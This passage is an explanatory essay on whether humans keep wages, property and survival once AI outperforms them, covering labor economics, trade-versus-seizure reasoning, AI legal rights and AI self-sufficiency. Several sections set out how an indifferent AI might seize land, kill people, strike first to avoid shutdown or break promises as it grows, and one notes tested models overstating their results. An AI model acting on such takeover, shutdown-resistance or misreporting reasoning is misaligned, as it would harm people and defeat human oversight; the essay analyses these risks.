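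The writer Maxwell Tabarrok gives three reasons why people shouldn't expect the same fate as horses. First, he thinks engines were almost perfect substitutes for horses, but AI isn't a perfect substitute for people. He calls something a perfect substitute if it replaces a worker at the same rate in every task. An engine was about a hundred times better than a horse at both hauling and plowing. An AI might be worth a thousand programmers but only two economists, so people can specialize where the gap is smallest. Tabarrok notes that even college graduates aren't perfect substitutes for workers without degrees.

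One critic answered that an engine might have a hundred times a horse's horsepower and only ten times its torque, but a car buyer would choose the engine whichever mattered more. Others pointed out that horses had plenty of advantages, since they could find their way home, heal and produce more horses. Engines still replaced them, because manufacturers could build engines much faster than farmers could raise horses. By one commenter's estimate, a new human worker takes 20 years and about $300,000 to produce, and a new AI worker takes about 20 minutes. As Tabarrok says, uneven abilities give people a comparative advantage, but people can live on their work only if the wage covers their upkeep. He concedes that AI could make the things people produce so plentiful that prices for those things fall faster than people's productivity rises.

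Tabarrok's next reason is that people, unlike horses, can use new technology. A farmer who gets a tractor produces far more food. Such gains have been an important source of wage growth, and Barnett also relies on them when he expects wages to hold up for some years. But an AGI can drive the tractor too. The history of horses is also a warning, because they did well for a while after the first railroads created more goods to haul over short distances, and were replaced only when engines spread to other vehicles.

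Finally, Tabarrok argues that people own the AIs and will spend much of the new wealth on things that other people make, whereas hardly any of the wealth from engines was spent on the services of horses. This is probably his strongest point about an economy that people control, but it depends entirely on that control. If people lost it, they might own no AIs, just as horses owned no engines.

### When AI firms undercut human employers

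Restrepo's model leaves out firms, which matter because people usually earn more by working together. *Organizing Intelligence* (Imas, Koh and Legg, 2026), a Google DeepMind paper, models an economy in which people and AIs form competing firms. A firm's output depends on its members' skills and on how well they coordinate. Better coordination lets a firm grow larger before extra members get in each other's way.

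Their main example has six coders, six writers and two coordinators. The coders are poor at writing and the writers are poor at coding, but together they make a strong team, so a firm of people can beat an AI that is better than the average person. Pay is measured in units of the cost of running one copy of the AI, and anyone who stays out of work gets 0.25. Without AI, coders and writers earn 4.15. When AI matches the average person, they all keep their jobs but earn 2.90. When AI becomes better than anyone at both coding and writing, but no better at coordinating, they all still have work but earn 0.39, about nine tenths less than they earned without AI.

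If AI also gets good enough at coordinating, each copy produces more as the firm grows, so the largest firm has the lowest costs. In one of the paper's examples, small human firms survive beside AI firms until that point. Large AI firms then undercut them, the human firms close, and wages fall to what people could get without a job. Where people and AIs work in separate firms, even a small improvement can end human employment all at once. In a version of the coders-and-writers example where people can get 1 without working, all twelve specialists lose their jobs together when AI-only firms become cheaper.

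Imas and colleagues stress that these are scenarios, not forecasts. The wage falls in a single jump only in an unlimited market. They also cite estimates that today's AI teams coordinate badly, so that doubling a team's size raises output by only about 40 to 60%. In the paper's superintelligence case, some people still find work as specialists in a small market. But that case describes AI only just past the threshold of superintelligence, and the paper doesn't consider what happens to human employment as AI improves further.

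The most important number in the model for survival is what people get without a job, which Imas and colleagues treat as given. In practice it might be a pension, support from relatives or a plot of land, and each of those depends on someone honoring a claim. If AI also bids up the price of land, it could take away both people's jobs and their fallback.

### Would people pay extra for human work?

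Even if AI could make everything better and more cheaply, people might still prefer some things to come from other people. Restrepo argues that enough compute could in principle make up for a missing human touch, and asks whether anyone would insist on a human therapist if they could have a team of superhuman experts who knew them perfectly and never got tired. But he thinks hospitality, live performances and entertainment may take so much compute to replicate that people keep the work, though without rising wages.

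Alex Imas, in *What will be scarce?*, is more hopeful. He expects jobs to move to what he calls the relational sector, meaning goods and services whose value depends partly on a person providing them, such as teaching, nursing, hospitality and art. As AI makes ordinary goods cheap, people can afford more and spend more of their income on these services. One precedent is farming, which employed about 40% of American workers in 1900 and employs less than 2% today. Imas cites research that attributes over three quarters of such shifts to rising incomes and the rest to falling prices. On this view, labor's share of income could shrink but wouldn't go to zero.

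Imas also has experimental evidence that AI makes a product feel less exclusive. In a study with Graelin Mandel, people bid for art prints. They valued human-made art 44% more when the print was the only copy, but AI-generated art only 21% more.

An experiment with computer games points the other way. In *Creative destruction*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had people design games with an AI coding agent and had an AI design games by itself. In three studies with 1,025 participants, buyers preferred the AI's games, even to those of professionals in creative industries. In the first study, they would pay an average of 47 cents to play an AI-designed game instead of a basic version, and 37 cents to play one by a human amateur. Across the studies, the AI's lead was 6.8 cents when buyers didn't know who had designed a game and 6.0 cents when they did, and the gap between those two leads was too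 small to distinguish from chance. Buyers who weren't told who had designed a game couldn't tell the AI's games from the humans'.

These findings don't really conflict, since someone buying a minute of entertainment may not care who designed it, while someone buying a unique artwork or a friendly conversation might. An AI also wrote the code for every game, so the experiment tested whether buyers value human ideas more than whether they value human craftsmanship. *Human-Provenance Verification should be Treated as Labor Infrastructure in AI-Saturated Markets* (2026) similarly concludes from the wider evidence that labels showing that a person made something raise what buyers will pay in certain areas, but that there is no direct evidence yet that human labor in general will become a luxury good. The relational sector could support a lot of jobs in a rich society, but it is still uncertain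 whether it could support billions of people.

### Without human buyers or owners

Most of these reasons for optimism depend on something that people could lose along with control.

| Reason to expect a living wage | What it depends on | If an indifferent AI is in control |
|---|---|---|
| AI has better uses for its compute (Smith, Restrepo) | Compute being harder to expand than land and energy | Still applies, while people's work saves more than their upkeep costs |
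| Governments limit data centers (Smith) | A state that can overrule the AI | No longer applies |
| People own the AI and the land (Restrepo, Tabarrok) | Someone enforcing their ownership | Applies only if the AI respects their property |
| Customers prefer human service (Imas, Tabarrok) | Human customers with money to spend | People can serve one another, but the AI doesn't pay for it |
| New tools make people more productive (Tabarrok) | Access to the tools | The AI decides who gets them |

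After loss of control, people might still prefer human barbers and teachers, but they might not be able to pay them enough to live on. In Smith's rich society, customers can pay $300 for a haircut because they receive a share of what AI produces. If that income stops, people can still pay one another for services, but this doesn't bring in food or electricity from the part of the economy that the AI runs. To buy those, they need income from their own land or from any work the AI still pays them to do.

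The argument from scarce compute holds up best, because it doesn't depend on the AI liking people or on anyone owning it. An indifferent AI short of chips and robots would have a reason to employ people whose work saved it more resources than it used to feed them. But a wage today can also support children, retired parents and anyone too ill to work, whereas an AI that only wanted the labor would have no reason to feed them. And if it could order people to work instead of hiring them, it would have no reason to give them more than their upkeep, even if *A* × CEU were far higher.

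People with enough land to feed themselves could try to do without the AI's wages and work for one another, much as in Restrepo's zone without AGI. But if an AI needs only one kilowatt-hour to do an hour's worth of human work, it could get more than eight times as much work out of the same fields as the people could. They would be safe only as long as the AI left them their land.

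## Would a stronger AI trade with people or take what they own?

An indifferent AI strong enough to take people's land would have three quantities to compare. *V* is what the land is worth to the AI, *C* is the cost of seizing it, and *G* is what the AI would gain by continuing to trade with the owners. Taking pays only if

*V* − *C* > *G*

The essay *Might law save us from uncaring AI* starts from much the same condition. On the simplest reading, once an AI can replace people immediately and use their resources much better, "the human is better dead". In Armstrong's example of hamburgers and cat videos, *V* is 10,000 joules and *G* is 10, so the AI should take the energy unless doing so would use more than 9,990 joules.

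Even if human labor becomes worthless and *G* is zero, the AI does better to leave people alone as long as it would lose more by robbing them than their property is worth. An argument for survival can therefore succeed by showing that *C* is high or *V* is low. But *V* must also include any safety the AI would gain by removing people who might build a rival to it.

### Would people be as useless to AI as ants are to people?

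People who expect no trade often point out that humans don't trade with ants. Katja Grace (2023), of the research group AI Impacts, thinks they misunderstand why. Ants could do plenty of useful work, such as clearing pipes, chasing other insects off crops and cleaning the outsides of tall buildings. By her estimate, a million ants eat about 2 kilograms of food a day, or about $3 worth of sugar. If they worked for $5, they could probably clean the floor of a small cafeteria more cheaply than a human cleaner, who charges around $35 an hour. People couldn't get this work by force, because they can only kill the ants and take their dirt and crumbs.

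Grace argues that people don't trade with ants because they can't tell ants what they want or what they would give in return. Even a warning to leave the house or be killed would save both sides trouble if ants could understand it. AI can talk to people, so the comparison fails on this point.

Some readers replied that language isn't the only obstacle, because an ant also can't understand a cleaning job, plan it or remember that it agreed to do it. Grace acknowledges that ants may lack the memory and lasting identity to keep a promise for five minutes. A superintelligence might likewise find people slow and unreliable. But Grace doubts that a trading partner has to grasp everything the smarter side thinks, and people can understand an offer of food for work.

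A stronger reply is that cheaper technology would replace people anyway. Ants would be worth hiring because humans can't yet build robots as small and capable. If humans could build them, they would have little reason to negotiate with ants, even if the ants could talk well. Grace concedes that AI will probably be able to do everything people do at some point, although she expects people to remain useful in some niches for a while. Horses are a better guide than ants to what happens after that. People communicated with horses well enough to get a lot of work done, but still replaced them with engines.

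Grace is right that a huge difference in power doesn't by itself make trade worthless. But the trade she describes would protect people only while they can do something that an AI can't get more cheaply from a machine. Communication doesn't guarantee good terms either. People can give dogs instructions and rewards, but they still bred wolves into more convenient animals.

### Barnett's case for leaving people alone

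Matthew Barnett expects wages to fall below subsistence eventually, but he is much more hopeful that AI will avoid violence. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's essay *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, he argued that even a very powerful AI with advanced nanotechnology would probably not take people apart for their atoms.

An AI that tried to kill people for the matter in their bodies would need resources to fight them as well as to process the bodies, since most people will fight hard against anyone they discover is trying to kill them. It would also have to overcome the laws and norms meant to stop agents from preying on one another. If it succeeded, others would know it as a predator, and other AIs might refuse to trust it for fear of being next. In return, it would get only a small amount of ordinary matter, for which other raw materials are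 almost perfect substitutes.

Barnett compares this to the relationship between the United States and Costa Rica, which has no army. Although the United States could invade and occupy Costa Rica very easily, it would presumably gain even less than it lost, so an invasion wouldn't be rational. Barnett's critics therefore have to show that an AI would gain more than it lost by killing people, not just that it would lose very little.

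Barnett also describes a man who cares only about himself. The man obeys the law, and doesn't even exploit loopholes, because otherwise he might go to prison and nobody would want to do business with him. From the outside, he looks like a decent citizen. Barnett concludes that an AI could behave peacefully without sharing human values, as long as it had to live among others who could reward or punish it.

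The Costa Rica example depends partly on Armstrong's point that conquest spoils much of what makes a country valuable today. *AGI and war* argues that this changes after AGI. Labor becomes cheap, natural resources become relatively expensive, and people live off their property, which is easy to steal. In the essay's example, the United States annexes Mexico, kills its population and runs more copies of its own AGIs there. The United States would get the resources and could replace the lost workers, so it would lose little of what it used to gain from trade. In terms of the condition above, *V* rises and *G* falls, and only the cost of attacking still protects the victims.

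Barnett's point about substitutes also applies better to human bodies than to the land that feeds them. How much the AI would gain from that land depends on physical quantities, and whether anyone could punish it for attacking is a separate question.

### What if an attack costs almost nothing?

Barnett accepts that a rational AI would kill people for any benefit at all if it lost nothing by doing so, but he doubts that condition would hold. His critics under *The Sun is big* answer that a sufficiently advanced AI could lose almost nothing by winning before people knew they were in a fight. One adds that the benefit isn't trivial, because extra energy early on would let the AI send out more space probes sooner and reach stars that would otherwise move out of range as the universe expands.

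Barnett thinks this scenario puts a superintelligence into a world that otherwise looks like that of 2024. He expects dangerous technologies to arrive gradually and spread widely, so that people can develop defenses as they go. By then, some people may have moved their minds onto computers and no longer have bodies to attack. A critic replies that nobody has a theory of how much capability a given investment in AI will produce. If people don't know when jumps in capability will come, their average forecast looks like a smooth curve, but actual progress may not be smooth.

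Gradual progress would certainly help, but defenses protect people only while people, or AIs on their side, operate them. Once an AI that nobody can overrule runs the factories, networks and power stations, it may well run the defenses too. Barnett's reply is therefore a more convincing argument that people might keep control than that they would be safe after losing it.

The choice also depends on how far ahead the AI plans, because it would bear the losses from an attack once but could use what it took for as long as it liked. Suppose that it could get one more unit of value a year from a region by using the land itself than by trading with the people there, and that seizing the region would use up 100 units. Seizing it would leave the AI 50 units worse off after 50 years but 900 units better off after 1,000 years. An AI with an insatiable goal might well plan that far ahead, so people's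 resistance would have to inflict very large losses to deter it.

The same issue came up in a debate about mosquitoes, where one participant argued that if people could negotiate with mosquitoes, feeding them stored blood would take fewer resources than wiping them out, and that better technology should reduce the resources needed for both. That is a fair objection to the assumption that progress helps only the attacker. Another participant answered that killing people would use the AI's resources only once, whereas people use land and energy for as long as they live.

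A bad reputation could keep harming the AI year after year, so concern for its reputation might protect people for longer than their own resistance would. But this protection requires other agents who are strong enough to affect the AI and who care how it treated people. Barnett's critics expect the first AI with a decisive advantage to have no equals, or none that care about humans. One commenter suggested that the AI would still worry about meeting alien AIs, since it might take millions of years to be sure that there were none. Sparing its makers would take few resources and would help show that it could be trusted.

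Another commenter replied that an AI would see humans as something like rocks, which can't negotiate. If alien AIs also saw humans that way, they would learn little from humanity's destruction about how the AI treats its equals. A logging company can clear a forest without losing its reputation for paying suppliers on time. But an alien AI that feared being the weaker party might look closely at how this one had treated the weak. This gives people some hope, but it relies on guesses about how alien AIs would judge, and they may not exist.

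### Could shared law protect human property?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks people worry too much about whether AI will have the right values. In *Prefer Law to Values*, he compares the future to choosing a country to retire in. Retirees want affordable goods, people they like and protection from thieves. They don't much care whether the locals need their skills or how the locals answer surveys about values. Hanson expects people to be in the same position once robots are vastly more capable than them. People would have little work to sell, but if the robots respected human property, people's "retirement income" should buy them a comfortable place in a very rich universe.

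This proposal uses law to make *C* large and doesn't rely on comparative advantage, since *G* may be close to zero. It also solves part of the wage problem, but only for people who own something.

Hanson's main reason to expect robots to respect human property is that they would use the same law to keep the peace among themselves. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* explains how that could work even if the AIs aren't kind. In a large group in which nobody is stronger than everyone else combined, the members all commit to defending whoever is attacked. An AI that wanted to rob people would then have to recruit members with a majority of the group's power, without anyone reporting it. Anyone it approached could be punished for joining or even for keeping quiet, and those who joined would have to worry that the next majority might rob them.

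The essay describes two ways the arrangement could fail. First, an AI stronger than everyone else combined needs no allies and can ignore the law. Second, there may be an obvious dividing line between humans and AIs. If every AI expects the others to side against humans, they can coordinate without a risky conspiracy, and each may feel sure that AIs won't be robbed next. The essay's hope is that a wide variety of robots and human–robot hybrids will blur the line. In *Seek Peace, Not Values*, Hanson similarly recommends that people and robots live intermingled, form alliances that include both, and keep the peace through the same institutions. He adds that he isn't claiming that robots' values make no difference.

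Mixing might help early on, but AIs could easily draw a different line, between those who help enforce the law and those who only benefit from it. If people contributed nothing to enforcement, the AIs could drop them from the agreement without weakening it. Hanson's proposal is therefore strongest where many similarly powerful AIs fear one another and struggle to agree on whom to exclude.

One reader objected that if engineers could make robots value obedience to the law, they could presumably give them other good values too. This is a problem for Hanson only if the robots obey because of how people built them, rather than because they fear one another. Another reader pointed out that the law would also need an effective way to stop any one AI from gathering all the power. Laws can also change. *Might law save us from uncaring AI* defines law so that legalized theft still counts as a breach,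 but people who had lost control would have no vote on whether to legalize it.

### Why a growing AI can't make a reliable promise

Suppose people's land is worth 60 units of resources to an AI, and seizing it would use up 100. The AI promises to leave the land alone, and for now it does better by keeping its promise. Ten years later, it is much stronger and could seize the land using only 20 units. It would now gain 40 by breaking the promise, and people have no new way to enforce it. They could have predicted this at the start, so the promise was never worth much, even if the AI had no plan to break it.

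A party that is growing stronger can't credibly promise to keep today's terms, because it will later be able to demand better ones. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, note that this commitment problem can cause a war even when neither side wants one. The side that is stronger now may attack because it expects to be at the other's mercy later. They cite the Peloponnesian War and arguably the First World War as examples. While people are still in control, they have a reason to shut down an AI that is gaining on them, and the AI has a reason to resist or strike first. Once people have lost control, they can no longer act early and can only rely on the AI's promise to keep the terms.

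A contract not to attack wouldn't solve this. Salib, a law professor, and Goldstein, a philosopher, point out that if either side broke such a contract and won, there would be no working court left to hear the case, and perhaps nobody left to bring it.

### Giving AIs contracts and property

Salib and Goldstein therefore propose a different use of contracts. They start with a game in which people and an AGI with conflicting goals each decide whether to attack. The payoffs in the game are illustrative.

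| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| **AI attacks** | 1,000 each | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| **AI leaves people alone** | AI 0, people 5,000 | 3,000 each |

Each side gets more by attacking, whatever the other does. It gets 1,000 instead of 0 if the other side attacks, and 5,000 instead of 3,000 if the other side is peaceful. So both attack and get 1,000 each, although each would have got 3,000 if both had stayed peaceful. Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

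A right not to be deleted might make it less dangerous for the AI to stay peaceful. In one version, people still exploit the AI but have to treat it better, so it gets 1,500 units and they get 3,500. The AI then prefers obeying to fighting, and people prefer exploiting it to leaving it alone. This works only because there are 5,000 units to divide. The AI needs more than 1,000 to keep the peace and people need more than 3,000, so if a one-sided attack yielded only 3,999, no division could satisfy both. The AI would also expect people to withdraw the right eventually, because they would get more without it.

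Salib and Goldstein write about promises that people make to AI, but their reasoning also applies to promises that AI makes to people. If an AI in control promised to leave people their land, it would have to give up whatever else it could have done with the land, and people would have the same reason to doubt the promise.

They propose letting AIs make enforceable contracts, own property and sue for harm, as corporations can. An AI might design a vaccine in return for some computing time. Each deal is small enough for an ordinary court to enforce. In the model, each side gains 3 units per exchange, so after 1,667 exchanges each has 5,001 units, more than either could have got by attacking.

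The model leaves out discounting, which is counting later gains for less than earlier ones. Salib and Goldstein say that including it would generally just require more exchanges before trade beat attacking. That is true only if the discount is very small. If each exchange counts for 0.1% less than the one before, all future exchanges together are worth 3,000, which is less than the 5,000 prize for attacking, so trade never catches up. The result is the same if there is a 0.1% chance after each exchange that trade will end for good. The model also keeps the prize fixed, although there would be more to seize as both sides grew richer.

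Even in the most favorable version, either side still does better to attack if it expects an attack. Salib and Goldstein think giving AIs legal rights would help by showing that people intended to cooperate. They would deny AIs broad privacy rights because two sides that can't judge each other's strength find it harder to compromise. Their joint article takes no firm position on political rights, but Goldstein's other work on conflict between people and AI considers giving AIs citizenship or a democratic state of their own.

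The evidence that trade promotes peace among humans is fairly good. Salib and Goldstein cite research finding less religious conflict in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had historically traded. In an experiment, Israelis who received Israeli and Palestinian stocks to trade became more likely to vote for peace. A review of research on trade and war found about twice as many studies linking trade with peace as finding the opposite. But in all these cases both sides were human, and neither could copy its own workers to replace the other's.

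Salib and Goldstein say their proposal would help only with AIs of moderate power, which could threaten humanity but would suffer real losses in a war and could still gain from trade. It would not help against an AI that can win with almost no losses and has no use for human work. If the first candidates for rights are that powerful, they write, "We are dead either way." Like Smith, they make an exception for an AI that is short of energy.

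Rights could also help a moderately powerful AI grow past that limit, since it could spend its earnings on becoming stronger. To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein propose forbidding AIs to improve themselves without human oversight, making them report how they use their compute, and setting penalties high enough to deter them from gathering power. They also want people to invest in defenses, including an off switch, which would be useful even if it worked only some of the time. All of this requires a government that the AI can't overrule. Without one, people would have to rely on the AIs to keep upholding the rules, because they could no longer enforce them.

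Barnett makes a similar proposal in *Consider granting AIs freedom*, arguing that legal freedoms would give AIs less reason to rebel or steal. In *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, he calls the outcome he hopes for "peaceful disempowerment". People would lose much of their share of wealth, status and decision-making, but AIs wouldn't kill them, steal everything they owned or strip them of all their rights. Many people could live well this way. But Barnett describes this outcome more than he explains what would make AIs stick to it once they were stronger than people.

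### What happened when Europeans met Native Americans

European colonization is a useful test because it involved both trade and taking. Europeans and Native Americans traded furs and deerskins on a large scale for generations, though critics of the trade argument sometimes say they hardly traded. Massachusetts for a time accepted wampum, beads that Native Americans made from shells, as legal money. Colonists also bought large areas of land. The Europeans' advantage in weapons didn't stop any of this, as Grace's argument about ants would suggest.

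Trade with Native Americans also didn't stop Europeans from taking most of the continent. As Yudkowsky points out, Native Americans' labor wasn't necessarily worth more to the settlers than the land they lived on. Fur traders needed Native hunters to stay where they were, but farmers wanted the hunting grounds. As more settlers arrived, the land became more valuable to them and easier to seize, which gave them more reason to break earlier agreements, an example of the commitment problem.

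In 1832, the US Supreme Court ruled that the state of Georgia had no authority over Cherokee territory. Six years later, soldiers forced the Cherokee to leave anyway, under a treaty that only a small faction had signed, and thousands of them died. This gives Hanson's critics a clear example of a working legal system that protected the settlers' property well enough but not that of the Cherokee.

The comparison isn't exact. European powers competed with one another, and Native nations could sometimes use that rivalry to get better terms, which gives some support to the hope that several competing AIs would be safer than one. Native Americans also survived as peoples, and some nations still hold land and treaty rights. But some settlers and their descendants came to believe they owed Native Americans something, and an indifferent AI would not.

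## How long will AI need people to keep it running?

An AI could be strong enough to take everything people own and still need them to repair its power stations. If it killed them, the electricity would eventually fail and its computers would stop. Samuel Butler suggested in 1863 that machines would need people's help to reproduce. In the modern version of the argument, even an AI indifferent to people would keep them alive because it couldn't run without them.

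### Depending on people and trading with them

An AI that needs people to keep it running would lose far more if they disappeared than one that only trades with them. It couldn't carry on alone, whereas the trading AI would lose only the gains from trade.

Suppose an AI's data center produces $1 million of value a day, and 100 technicians keep the cooling system working for $300 a day each. If one of them quits, the AI can hire another at the same wage, because plenty of people can do the job. But if everyone who can do the job dies, the chips overheat and the AI loses the whole $1 million a day. The AI's reason to keep technicians alive depends on that total loss, while their wage depends on what one more technician adds, so people could be badly paid even if the AI needs them alive.

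In the earlier comparison between trading and taking, this loss is part of *C*, the cost of an attack, and it could easily exceed the value of everything the AI might seize. But it deters the AI only if the AI knows about it, so an AI that overestimated how well its robots could keep it running might kill everyone and then break down.

### What AI would have to do for itself

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation organization METR, described an AI population as self-sufficient if it could go on copying itself indefinitely after every human had died. Self-sufficiency depends on what people have already built as well as on how capable the AI is. An AI might be skilled enough to run a power grid with robots but have too few robots to do it.

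Just to stay switched on, the AIs would have to keep power stations running and repair, and eventually replace, their chips and buildings. They could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same hardware. To multiply further, they would have to mine high-purity quartz, turn it into silicon wafers, etch the wafers into chips, and build new data centers and power stations. In the long run they would also have to find substitutes for scarce materials and cope with heat, pollution and geomagnetic storms.

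Making chips may be the hardest part for AI to take over. In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, a debate with the journalist Timothy B. Lee, Cotra defends her view that AI could soon manage all this. Lee asks what would happen if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished but the machines and textbooks remained. He thinks the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories, because thousands of workers in Taiwan know things about particular machines that are hard to learn from a book. Cotra replies that companies have a strong financial reason to train AI on that knowledge, since demand for AI chips is already straining TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes them. She also expects AI to get better at learning unfamiliar jobs through reading and trial and error.

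Mining and repair are difficult because the work is scattered. Lee points out that if AI needs a metal from a mine in Chile, someone has to be there to do whatever the machines can't. Other people have to climb poles to replace fiber-optic cables or crawl through tight spaces to connect them. Even if machines do 99% of each job, somebody has to be nearby for the other 1%.

Transport is much more automated than construction. *Where Autonomy Works* (Rivière and Denain, 2026), a survey for Epoch AI, found that autonomous robots already deliver food in several cities, move goods around warehouses and inspect remote infrastructure reliably. In construction, which AI would need for data centers and power stations, robots mostly handle separate steps such as demolition, bricklaying and surveying, and the United States is short of hundreds of thousands of skilled construction workers.

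Repair work requires hands as well as mobility. The survey rated robots on several tasks that test this, as of February 2026:

| Task | What robots had done | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Picking varied items in a warehouse | Over 99% reliability in commercial use | Production deployment |
| Sorting packages on a conveyor belt | About 95% accuracy for an hour, four times slower than a worker | Validated in lab |
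| Connecting cables inside a computer case | Nobody had tried the full task; one robot plugged in rigid connectors every time, taking 27 seconds each | Significant limits in lab |
| Inserting small objects, such as keys | One company's robot unlocked a door about five times slower than a person; its robots succeeded about 52% of the time across a set of hard tasks | Significant limits in lab |
| Assembling furniture | A robot positioned planks while a person put in the screws | Early research stage |

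Few robots have shown they can apply a skill to new objects or new places, and Rivière and Denain think this is a bigger obstacle than speed. Robots typically take 3 to 10 times as long as people, but they can work 20 hours a day. Adapting to new conditions matters more for repair than for warehouse work, because a warehouse can be arranged to suit its robots, while a repair robot has to deal with whatever has broken.

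Machines can do a lot in factories when people arrange everything in advance. IMD's *Beyond chatbots* (2025) describes a plant near Mount Fuji where robots made by the Japanese company FANUC have assembled other FANUC robots since 2001, without light, heat or human supervision. But assembly is only one step in making a robot, and the plant would soon stop if nobody supplied it with parts and electricity.

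Cotra guesses that today's AI population needs tens of millions of people to sustain it, and Lee agrees. Cotra wants someone to map the whole production chain, count the people essential to it, and track that number over time.

### Research is changing faster than physical work

Anthropic reported in an October 2026 securities filing that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September. Using ratings by its own models, the company also estimated that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February.

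AI that writes most of the code can still need people. Epoch AI's *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026) tested whether two models could invent a training method as good as a recent human one they hadn't seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%, and both overstated their results. Two newer models did better, but they already had information about the human method and still didn't fully solve the task.

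In her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence, Cotra suggests measuring an industry's dependence on people by how far its output would fall if nobody worked in it. Farm output would fall by 100%, because tractors need drivers. She calls AI *adequate* in an industry once it could produce at least something without people. It reaches *parity* when removing the AI would reduce output more than removing the people, and *supremacy* when removing the people would increase output.

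Cotra thinks AI research is already close to adequacy, and that supremacy could follow it by about three years. She expects AI production, which includes everything from chip factories to power stations, to come later. She thinks AI would by then learn physical skills quickly, and the remaining work would mainly be installing it widely and building enough robots.

For human survival, the most important of these milestones is adequacy in AI production. An AI that reached it could kill everyone and keep running, even if its output fell by 90%. People could still be useful to it long afterward, so it would normally do better to wait. But if it feared that people were about to shut it down or build a rival, it might kill them anyway, accept the lost output, and rebuild.

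### Do people still improve AI's decisions?

People might remain valuable as advisers even after robots took over the physical work. Researchers can test this by comparing the performance of people alone, AI alone, and the two together. If the team does better than the person alone but no better than the AI alone, the person isn't improving on what the AI can already do.

Chess has the longest record of human–computer teams. In "freestyle" tournaments between 2005 and 2008, players could use any computer help, and these teams, known as centaurs, had considerable success. *Freestyle Chess Versus Computers Alone* used a later chess program to rate the moves in 850 team performances and a similar number by computers from the same years. When performances were ranked by how often they matched the move the program rated best, teams took 85 of the top 100 places. But the teams' average error was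 slightly higher than the computers', so even then their advantage depended on the measure.

As programs improved, a player's chess skill mattered less. Krakowski and colleagues (2023) followed 112 players through ordinary tournaments, centaur tournaments, and engine tournaments in which programs played without human intervention. In ordinary chess, a player rated 183 points higher (one standard deviation) was about 22 percentage points more likely to win. In centaur and engine chess, the player's rating no longer predicted wins. Draws rose from 39% of ordinary games to 54% of centaur games and 77% of engine games. People still chose and tuned the programs, which took different skills.

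Correspondence chess, in which players can spend days on a move and consult programs, has gone further in the same direction. Jon Edwards, who won the 32nd world championship, writes in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess* that he won only two games in the final, one of them because of a clerical error. Strong tournaments now regularly end without a win, and ten players shared the next world title. If human judgment still added much, the players with the best judgment should win more often, although the draws don't prove that people add nothing, because perfect play may lead to a draw.

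*What Counts as Strategic Reasoning?* (2026), a review of chess research, explains why human involvement can make a chess program's play worse. Once the program is much stronger than its human partner, the person has many more chances to spoil a move than to improve one. According to the review, people can still help by setting goals, choosing tools and handling exceptions.

In *Modeling the Centaur*, Shoresh (2024) paired Leela, a very strong chess program, with Maia, a program that imitates human players, and found that the best combination of their moves could beat either alone. Shoresh also trained a network to recognize which partner had the advantage in a position, and it did this better than a chess expert. The experiment supports the idea that a weaker partner can be useful, but the weaker partner was itself a program, so an AI that found human-style judgment useful might get it from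 an imitation. *Will AI find us useful to keep around?*, from If Anyone Builds It, similarly argues that a superintelligence wanting diverse advice could design AI minds that differed from one another more than people do.

The evidence from medical diagnosis is similar but less settled. In a 2024 trial, 50 physicians worked through written cases with or without GPT-4. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports median scores of 76% with the model and 74% without it, while the model alone scored 16 points higher than the physicians without it. But *Calibrated Reliance on Large Language Models for Personalized Surgical Care* notes that the comparison with the model alone was exploratory. It also describes a trial of 92 physicians in which GPT-4 raised scores by 6.5 points on cases about how to treat a patient.

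A better way of working with AI seems to help clinicians. In *From Tool to Teammate*, 70 clinicians and a custom version of GPT assessed cases independently, and the AI then compared their answers. Clinicians scored 85% when they saw the AI's opinion first and 82% when they gave theirs first, compared with 75% using ordinary resources. The AI alone scored 90%, but its lead over the teams could be due to chance. The trial therefore gives no evidence that adding clinicians improved on the AI's score, though it doesn't establish that they lowered it.

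The broadest evidence comes from meta-analyses, which pool many experiments. In 2024, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone combined 370 results from 106 experiments. Teams of a person and an AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, a unit based on how much scores usually vary, but trailed the better of the two partners by 0.23. According to *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), teams beat the better partner by 0.46 when that was the person, and trailed it by 0.54 when it was the AI. *Confirmation bias* (2025) adds that teams tended to show losses when making decisions and gains when creating content, and that the studies from 2022 and 2023, taken alone, showed no overall gain or loss.

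The same researchers have since built an automated version that covers only generative AI, such as chatbots. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) combines 1,955 results from 420 papers and finds nearly the same pattern. Teams of people and AI beat people alone by 0.53. In the 171 results that also included the AI alone, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone, by 0.35. Teams did better when people and AI handled separate parts of a task, but the analysis can't show that dividing the work caused the improvement.

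People might also do better if they learned when to trust the AI. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) reanalyzed the 74 papers behind the 2024 results and found that teams outperformed both the person and the AI working alone when people received explanations from the AI as well as feedback on whether they had been right. When people received explanations but no feedback, teams did worse than the better of the two working alone.

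In most of these experiments, a person has the final say and can overrule a correct AI. An AI in control could ignore bad advice, so human advisers would be useful to it if it could identify in advance the questions on which they were right often enough to justify the time and resources it spent on them. The evidence suggests that people can sometimes meet that standard with current AI, but it gives little reason to expect that they would with a superintelligence.

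### Would AI need people to check its work?

Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, argue that people's most important work will be checking what AI does. More computing power keeps making tasks cheaper to automate, but checking the results takes human time and experience, which can't grow nearly as fast. The gap between what AI can do and what people can check therefore widens, and checking becomes the scarce resource.

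Catalini and colleagues don't expect this role to be secure. They describe a Missing Junior Loop, in which AI does the routine work that junior staff need as practice to become experts. They also describe a Codifier's Curse, in which existing experts help replace themselves by recording their judgments in a form that companies can use to train AI. Companies are also tempted to save money by using AI's work unchecked. Having one AI check another might not solve the problem, because both can have the same blind spots.

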